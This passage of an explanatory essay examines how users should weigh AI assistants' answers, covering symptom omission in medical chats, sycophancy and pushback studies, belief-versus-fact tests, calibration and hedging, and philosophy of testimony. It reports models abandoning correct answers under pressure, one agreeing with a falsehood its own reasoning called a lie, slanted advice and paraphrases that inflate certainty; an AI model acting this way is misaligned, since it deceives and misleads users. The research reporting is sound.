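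In the transcripts, each model mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when it had the full text. Even more relevant conditions were lost afterwards, when participants had to decide which suggestions to accept. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were right, so they were barely able to pick out the good suggestions.

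Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

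Participants who left out symptoms may not have known they were important. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, as real life does, and someone without medical training often can't tell which details matter. Doctors get around this by asking questions.

The models in this study date from 2024, and current ones know more medicine. But the older models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so better medical knowledge alone could not have removed most of the loss. Newer models may do better if they ask more questions. This needs to be tested with real people, because when Bean and colleagues used a model to play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

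### An answer about the case as described

A patient who asks for advice wants to know what is likely given all their symptoms, but the assistant can only say what is likely given their message. Its answer is in effect an average over all the people who might have sent that message, some of whom are much sicker than others.

The coverage calculation for missing news also applies to symptoms that a patient doesn't mention. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 80% of patients with a dangerous kind of headache have a stiff neck, compared with 5% of patients with a harmless kind. If everyone with a stiff neck mentioned it, a message that didn't mention one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and would cut the odds of danger to about a fifth. If only half of the people with a stiff neck mention it, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.975, or about 0.62, and the message is only slightly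 reassuring. An assistant that assumes an unmentioned symptom is absent will therefore be too optimistic.

A patient can avoid this by also saying which symptoms they don't have, but first they need to know which ones matter. They can ask the assistant which other symptoms would change its advice. The assistant judges what each symptom would imply, and the patient checks which ones are present.

### What an ideal exchange would achieve

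A result from economic theory describes how well such an exchange could go. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

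John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how two people could reach agreement by taking turns announcing their credences, each revising after hearing the other. If each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms, they will agree after a finite number of turns. They never have to describe their evidence, because each announcement reveals something about the evidence behind it.

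Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and the claim is that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in the group 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's numbers are grouped. The number is 1.

| Speaker | Credence announced | Numbers this rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | With 7–9, Ann would have said 0 |
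| Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 | With 5–8, Bob would have said 0 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4 | With 4–6, Ann would now be certain of 4 |
| Bob | 1/3 | None | They agree |

Ann announces the same number twice. The repetition changes Bob's mind because Ann would have said something else if the number had been 4.

Two reasoners can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin toss, Bob sees another, and the claim is that the coins match. Each gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Repeating these estimates would never change them, but if Ann and Bob told each other what they saw, both would know the answer. Even ideal reasoners can therefore lose information by exchanging only their conclusions, and exchanging their evidence always prevents this.

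These results assume that both people start with the same probabilities, report honestly, reason perfectly and know what the other might have observed, and that all of this is common knowledge. A user and an assistant fall well short of these conditions. The user can't inspect the training data, and the assistant usually can't tell whether a user who suggests a diagnosis is a cardiologist or is guessing. But the ideal still provides a standard for judging real exchanges, which is that listeners should revise their beliefs exactly as much as a statement's likelihood ratio justifies.

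### How far a hint moves a model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user seems to believe. Some movement is reasonable because users are often right, but models may move too far or not far enough.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this with three small open models. They asked each four-option multiple-choice question hundreds of times, with and without a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)," to see how often the models chose each option.

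On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether the model started out doubtful or fairly confident. Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds, but the factors here were far too large. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the typical factor was about 47 when the hint came from a professor and 11 when it came from a dog, and a friend had about as much influence as the dog.

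In another test, the researchers told two of the models exactly how reliable the source was. A predictor was right with probability r and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong answers. The correct factor is then:

r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

The table compares it with the models' typical factors, converted here from the average changes in log odds.

| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
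|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |

A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its prediction should have no effect. But the share of Qwen's answers that matched the prediction rose from 49% to 85%, and the share of Gemma's rose from 49% to 72%. Both models were more likely to choose the predicted answer even when the predictor was supposedly always wrong.

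Gemma also gave far too little weight to a predictor that was right 95% of the time. Its problem was more that it failed to distinguish good sources from bad ones than that it trusted sources too much in general. Both models could move away from an answer when the hint was explicit, choosing B less often if a professor thought the answer was not B. But they had trouble judging how much to trust a source from its stated accuracy.

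Larger models are better at this. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on questions each model had answered correctly, adding a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. They followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, much more often than the user. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

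Researchers often explain sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues argue that much of it is a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever appears in the conversation. To separate the two explanations, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

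### Pushback without new evidence

Users can also keep arguing after they get an answer. An ideal listener would treat a user's persistence as evidence only if the user would have given way if their own evidence had been weaker, as Ann would have in the number game.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a user who is confident, mistaken and never persuaded. Another model played this user and argued with the tested model for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions rested on false assumptions, such as that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road to detect cars. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false assumption as its own view.

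| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct position even in its first answer. The figures for turn 5 are still high, and they are closer to ordinary use because few people argue with an assistant for 25 turns.

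Some models in the study show their reasoning. In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light example, DeepSeek recognised in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, but agreed anyway. This looks more like an attempt to please than a revised estimate. Shapira and colleagues' explanation may be right for a single claim in a question, but a long argument can produce agreement that the model's own reasoning contradicts. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model has revised its estimate or is trying to please.

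A change of answer after pushback can also correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven leading models, with and without a line of pushback, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On arithmetic problems, pushback usually prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation. Without pushback, 15% of its replies showed new working. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

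A user who has challenged an answer should check whether the assistant's reply gives new reasoning or a new source. If the assistant changes its answer without giving either, the change is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

A model that resists one kind of pushback may give in to another. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that GPT-5 mini changed its verdict more often by 38 percentage points after an opposing opinion, but by only 5 points after a mild challenge that offered no opinion. For Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the opposing opinion. Models were also much easier to sway on questions where their answers already varied between attempts. Nine of the eleven models ran without a separate reasoning step, so they might behave differently when they can reason first.

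Sycophancy can also affect an answer that contains no false statement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined advice to people who were leaning towards one choice. Every model tested, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, gave more considerations for that choice than against it, and newer models were no better or worse than older ones. Each consideration may be accurate, but the user can learn little about which choice is better by counting them.

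### The user's belief and the facts

When a patient says, "I believe my headaches come from stress," the assistant learns what the patient believes, whether or not stress is the cause. A doctor taking a history would want to record the belief and investigate the cause separately.

Suzgun and colleagues reported in 2025 that models often fail to distinguish what a user believes from what is true. They gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but the models answered "no" more often when X was false.

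Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test in August with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were right 28 percentage points more often on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", and 50 points more often with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were right 14 points more often on false claims.

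The models' reasoning suggests why, because in 43% of the sampled cases they mainly checked whether the claim was true, which the user hadn't asked. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in 25% of those cases and 76% of the others. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can keep track of a user's belief but tend to answer a different question.

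This qualifies the 2025 finding, but the gap remained large for most phrasings. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, so the gap and the remedy may not apply to them. A user who gets a puzzling "no" should check whether the assistant means "you didn't say that" or "that isn't true".

A sycophantic model treats the user's belief in a claim as enough reason to accept it. This is the opposite of the mistake in the belief test, where the model denies that the user believes a claim because the claim is false.

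### Models that reject true information

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test, but it would be useless to a patient who remembers another symptom. ChatGPT wrongly stuck to its answer in this way when it rejected the newspaper's report of Machado's Nobel Prize.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same problem by including questions that the models had first answered wrongly and presenting a claim in favour of the right answer. Across all the questions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the prompt described the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, the rates were 98% for Sonnet 5 and only 27% for Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore did much better on sycophancy alone because it resisted new information in general, including information that should have changed its answer. Instructions to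 be less sycophantic also tended to make models less responsive to credible sources.

Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training made Llama 3.1 8B 33 percentage points less likely to give in, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing good evidence. Training the models both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones helped, but every model still showed the trade-off in some cases.

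### Giving evidence and giving a conclusion

Ma and colleagues also tested how the same models, before this training, responded to evidence. When a model's first answer was wrong, the researchers supplied a relevant passage, introducing it either as "a reference note" or with the words "I think". Llama 3.1 8B corrected 61% of its mistakes when the passage was presented as a reference note and 54% when it was presented as the user's opinion. Qwen3 8B corrected 54% and 40%, respectively.

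A patient with a test result should paste in the result and its source, so the assistant can interpret it, instead of saying "I think my iron is low." That statement could be based on a blood test, a tired week or a friend's remark, which differ greatly in how strongly they suggest low iron.

Evidence can lose its value if the user adds a wrong conclusion. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tried to correct three small models that had given wrong answers under pressure. When the user offered a true correction without any evidence, the models gave the right answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the user made a false claim but included a verified passage that contradicted it, they gave the right answer in only 24. The models mostly followed the claim over the passage. Larger models may read the passage more carefully, but a user who wants an independent reading can leave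 the conclusion out.

### Asking before and after stating a view

Suppose a user leans very slightly towards "yes" on a yes-or-no question, so the odds are about 1 to 1. If the user asks neutrally, the assistant gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the user states their view first and the assistant would otherwise have disagreed, it switches to the user's side at a fixed rate. The table uses the rates that Shapira and colleagues found for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on difficult multiple-choice questions, so it is only illustrative.

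| How the user asks | Assistant agrees if the user is right | Assistant agrees if the user is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | User's credence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| After stating a view, 21% switch | 92% | 29% | 3.2 | 76% |
| After stating a view, 78% switch | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 55% |

With the higher rate, the assistant's agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right, but its disagreement is still equally strong evidence that the user is wrong. The assistant switches to agreement at the same rate whether the user is right or wrong, so disagreement becomes rarer but remains nine times as likely when the user is wrong as when the user is right. A user who has already stated a view should therefore take the assistant's disagreement seriously.

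Agreement can mislead even if the assistant weighs the user's opinion perfectly. Suppose the user has evidence for a claim with a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes them from even odds to 80%. The assistant has separate evidence against the claim, with a ratio of 1/2. If the user reports being 80% confident, and the assistant correctly assumes that this reflects good evidence, it will combine the two ratios, get odds of 2 to 1, and answer "probably yes". The user may take this as support and become more confident, which would be correlation neglect, the radiologists' mistake. They should instead drop to 67%, because the "yes" comes from their own evidence and the assistant's evidence counts against the claim.

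It is therefore better to ask before stating a view. A user who has already stated one can start a new conversation, though this doesn't always help. Dutta and colleagues took questions that a model could answer correctly in two different wordings, then pressed it to accept a false answer. Once it did, they repeated the question, both in the same conversation and in a new one. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer to 96% of the questions. It then answered only 8% of those correctly in the same conversation, compared with 89% in a new one.

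A 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 accepted false answers almost as often, but then gave the right answer every time the researchers asked again in the same conversation. Six models accessed through online services accepted false answers 87 times in total. When asked again, they gave the right answer in 79 of those cases in the same conversation and 75 in a new one. Accepting a false answer in one reply therefore doesn't always affect the next, and for these models, starting a new conversation worked no better than asking again in the same one.

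Starting a new conversation also removes any true information the user has supplied. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that applied whenever a model changed its answer. The model had to answer the question again in two new conversations and could keep only an answer it gave in both. In one set of 200 cases, the rule eliminated the two false answers that had remained. But in another 200 cases, where the user had made a genuine correction, right answers fell from 163 to 0.

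A patient who starts a new conversation should copy over their symptoms and test results, but not their guess that the cause is stress.

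## Users who judge an answer by how confident it sounds

A patient who has given an assistant every symptom and test result still has to decide how much to trust its answer. Most patients can't check the answer themselves, so they judge it partly by how confident it sounds. "You have an iron deficiency" sounds more reliable than "This could be an iron deficiency." This difference helps only if the assistant sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right, and if the patient interprets the wording correctly.

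### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025), compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

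When a model produces text, it gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The researchers used these probabilities to measure the models' confidence, rather than asking the models to state it. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability of the letter the model chose, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". These probabilities are the model's internal confidence, whether or not they amount to a belief, and users don't normally see them.

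Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A source that is 80% confident in every answer, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and a user reads them all:

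| | Five answers with higher confidence | Five answers with lower confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% confident, 4 right | 40% confident, 2 right | 0 | 0.71 |
| User | 90% confident, 3 right | 70% confident, 3 right | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. The user is 30 points too confident about five answers and 10 points too confident about the other five, so the calibration error is 20 points, or 0.20.

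AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The model gives the right answer higher confidence in 12 pairs and equal confidence in 10, so it scores 17/24, or 0.71.

The calibration gap is the difference between the two calibration errors, here 0.20. The discrimination gap is the difference between the two AUC scores, here 0.21.

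Steyvers and colleagues found both gaps when people read the models' default explanations. The last column comes from a later experiment, which used explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
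| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Small GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Small GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people's AUC was about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because people overestimated them, but only about 0.02 for the small GPT-4o.

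The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The small version of GPT-4o answered 63% of the experiment's trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions. People would probably overestimate a model less in ordinary use, where more of its answers are right.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the later experiment, the models' explanations were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. People trusted answers more when the wording was surer, and also when the explanation was longer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra words didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was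 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies.

To get the results for matched explanations, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a fit at confidence levels up to 65%, and "sure" counted as a fit above 75%. Both gaps narrowed, but this was a simulation rather than a test of a working product. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. For GPT-3.5, however, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for default explanations.

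Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording didn't make their answers more accurate. It helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

### Confidence in newer models

The three models date from 2022 to 2024. Later work finds better calibration in some leading models, but calibration varies greatly with the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence in judging whether portraits were AI-generated was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the same model stated about 98% confidence in a question-answering test but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated in that test.

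In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate of success was 62%, but it succeeded about 10% of the time. Letting the model choose the conjectures probably widened the gap, because it would have picked many whose difficulty it had underestimated.

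Calibration tends to improve with model size and more reasoning, but newer models aren't always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the worst-calibrated model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent.

A user can correct for poor calibration more easily than for poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. If a model always states 98% and is right 82% of the time, the user can read "98%" as "82%", but still won't know which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUC, a measure of discrimination, usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half its correct answers to bring the rate down to 5%.

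A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak association between the two, on average, across 30 models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank words such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" much as people do, so vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main problem. But *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that a model can use the same hedge at very different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. So a user who has learned how often an assistant's "probably" is right about history can't assume it is right as often about chemistry.

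People can learn to correct for an AI system's confidence if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to guess from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, and told them the result after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt. Users of an assistant rarely find out at once whether an answer was right, so they probably learn much more slowly.

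### Hedges in the right and wrong places

A hedge is most useful when it appears on wrong answers and not on right ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people and recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one.

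Participants took the instructing person's side and decided whether to accept each of the AI's moves. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of the game:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original, generic message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
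| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

With the generic message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped because they could compare it with the target, which the AI couldn't see, and it didn't make the AI sound any less confident. Participants who saw the description and the well-placed hedges judged moves about as well as those who could see the board.

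The researchers could place the hedges well only because they knew which moves were wrong. When they instead added hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. Such a hedge has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of a mistake. But it sounded just as doubtful as the well-placed kind, and people accepted only 49% of the right moves that carried one, compared with 87% of the same moves when there was only a description.

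The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it didn't reflect some ambiguities. In separate tests, adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the model's uncertainty. The model tended to choose one look-alike almost as confidently as it chose the right piece. Models also rarely checked which piece the person meant. When working from images, GPT-4.1 responded to 3.5% of instructions with a clarifying question, and GPT-5 to 16.7%.

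An assistant can often help more by saying what it has understood than by saying how sure it is. For example, if it says "I've assumed you mean the March invoice", the user can catch a mistake that the assistant can't detect.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

An assistant could also show its uncertainty in more detail, so that users can see which part of an answer to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it as a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or a colour on each word. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

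Colouring the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% in the group without uncertainty information. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Scores for steps and scores for whole answers both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

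The colours may have misled people because they showed the probability of each word, not the probability that a claim was true. A word can have a low probability just because another word would fit equally well, such as "doctor" in place of "physician". The study can't show that the level of detail alone caused the differences, because the displays also differed in design and in how they calculated uncertainty.

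Simple confidence labels also have small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked low confidence 3.62. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

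### When a rewrite turns "may" into "is"

A model can also remove a writer's hedge before the text reaches the reader. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that offered a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of a chest X-ray. A model paraphrasing the report presented the disease as the cause.

The researchers asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model judged whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original. On average, GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty in 30% of its rewrites and Llama 3.3 70B in 49%, with the other models in between. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The changes can also build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after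 one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Larger models had the same problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the certainty of 56% of them and raised it in 32%. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, reduced the changes in news rewrites from 64% to 42% and made increases and decreases about equally common. The exact rates are uncertain because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, although the judging model's ratings matched the consensus better than the average person's did.

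The radiologist's "possibly" reflected the limits of what the X-ray could show. The model that paraphrased the report had no other information about the patient, so its firmer wording is not evidence that the disease is more likely. A reader who has only the paraphrase should check the original report before relying on how certain the paraphrase sounds.

### Whose information "might" refers to

Suppose a user's program keeps crashing, and an assistant that hasn't seen the code says, "It might be in the parser" (the part of the program that interprets its input). Parsers often cause such crashes, so the suggestion is reasonable given what the assistant knows. But if the user has already tested the parser and ruled it out, the suggestion is useless to them. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also false, because they disagree about whose information "might" refers to.

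On one account, "might" refers to the speaker's information, so "It might be in the parser" is true if nothing the speaker knows rules the parser out. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies describe a case that favours this view. Someone says that the keys might be in the drawer. A friend looks, finds nothing and complains. The speaker can reply that they only said the keys might be there, and that the keys might have been.

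On another account, whether something is possible depends on the information of a relevant group, which can include people outside the conversation. In a case from Keith DeRose, John has had a test that may rule out cancer, and his doctors have the result but Jane doesn't. If someone asks Jane whether it is possible that John has cancer, she can reasonably say that she doesn't know whether it's possible and will find out tomorrow. If only her own information mattered, she should say yes.

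John MacFarlane argues that the truth of a "might" statement depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. In his example, a person in a coffee queue overhears Sally say, "Joe might be in Boston." The listener saw Joe in Berkeley an hour ago, so thinks Sally is wrong. If Sally had said, "For all I know, Joe's in Boston," the listener would have accepted it as true. The speaker account can't easily explain this difference, because it gives the two sentences much the same meaning. The group account could include the listener in the group, but then Sally could hardly ever be sure enough to say "might", because any stranger who overheard her might know better.

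Experiments by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin cast some doubt on MacFarlane's example. People tended not to call such "might" statements false, but they thought the speaker should take them back after learning the facts.

In the parser case, the assistant's statement is true on the speaker account. On the group account, it is false if the group includes the user. On MacFarlane's account, it is false as assessed by the user and true as assessed by a colleague who knows no more than the assistant. Whichever account is correct, the user should tell the assistant about the morning's tests, because the statement shows only that the assistant's information does not rule out the parser.

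The assistant can also make its hedge clearer by saying what information it is based on: "From the error message alone, the parser is the most likely cause. Have you tested it?"

### What a stated 80% means

A percentage is more precise than "might", but people also read it in different ways. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

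A calibrated source is right about 80% of the time on questions of a certain kind that it answers with 80% confidence, based on the information it has. A listener with more information may be able to tell that a particular question belongs to a group that the source gets right much less often.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant says there is an 80% chance that the bug is in the parser. Of 100 users who get this answer, 80 have a bug in the parser. If each user then swapped in a different parser and reran the program, it would still crash for 5% of those with a parser bug, because two parsers can share a fault, and for 90% of the others.

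| | Still crashes | Stops crashing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the parser | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Bug elsewhere | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

If the program still crashes, the user's credence that the bug is in the parser should fall to 4/22, or 18%. If it stops crashing, it should rise to 76/78, or 97%. The assistant was right to say 80% to all 100 users, but each of them should change that estimate after the test. Better calibration would not have helped, because the assistant didn't have the test result. The user can apply the guru rule by giving the assistant the result and asking for a new estimate.

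The figure also depends on which questions count as similar. GPT-5.6 Sol's excellent calibration on portraits is no reason to trust its estimates about mathematical conjectures. But when tests show that an assistant is well calibrated on similar questions, a user with no further information has little reason to depart from its estimate of 80% just because it sounds too high.

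## The same sentence from a thermometer, an encyclopedia, a witness and an AI assistant

If a user accepts an assistant's 80% estimate because tests show it is well calibrated, the user is treating it like an instrument. People often believe a person for other reasons, such as thinking the person is honest. An assistant is harder to classify, because it answers in sentences as a person does but may have no beliefs to be honest about.

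Suppose an insurer wants to know whether ice could have made a car skid in Oslo one January morning, and four sources give the same sentence: "It was below freezing in Oslo that morning." A weather station's website displays it automatically when the thermometer reads below zero. An encyclopedia includes it in an article on that winter's cold spell. A witness who lives near the scene says it by phone, and an AI assistant writes it in reply to a question.

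Before believing the website, the insurer needs reason to think the thermometer works and doesn't sit beside a heating vent. The insurer relies on the encyclopedia's editors and their rules, often without knowing who wrote the article. Magnus notes in *On trusting chatbots* that changes to Wikipedia's policies made it harder to introduce misinformation. The witness must have been in a position to know the temperature and must be telling the truth. Philosophers disagree about what else the insurer needs before believing the witness, and this affects how they view the assistant.

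### Believing a witness

Reductionists such as Elizabeth Fricker require independent reasons for trusting a speaker. In her view, those reasons must concern this witness on this occasion. For example, the witness's other details might match photographs of the accident. Fricker argues that without such a requirement, people could believe an anonymous blogger merely because they had no reason for doubt.

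C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge are non-reductionists, who defend trusting testimony by default. Coady argues that nobody could establish that testimony in general is reliable before relying on it. People don't have time to confirm most of what they learn about history or medicine, and if they ask a second person to confirm what the first said, they are relying on testimony again. Fricker's requirement is easier to meet because it concerns only one speaker. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, and still seems entitled to believe the answer.

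The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Lackey's counterexample to default trust. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to be a report, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but also no reason to think that aliens use such notebooks to record facts. Lackey proposes a compromise in which listeners need only enough reason that believing the speaker is not irrational, but the speaker must also actually be reliable.

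The first users of ChatGPT were in a position a little like the finder's. Users now have years of experience with assistants, so most have some reason to trust one on ordinary subjects. Under Lackey's compromise, whether that reason is enough depends partly on how reliable the assistant really is, which users can't fully check.

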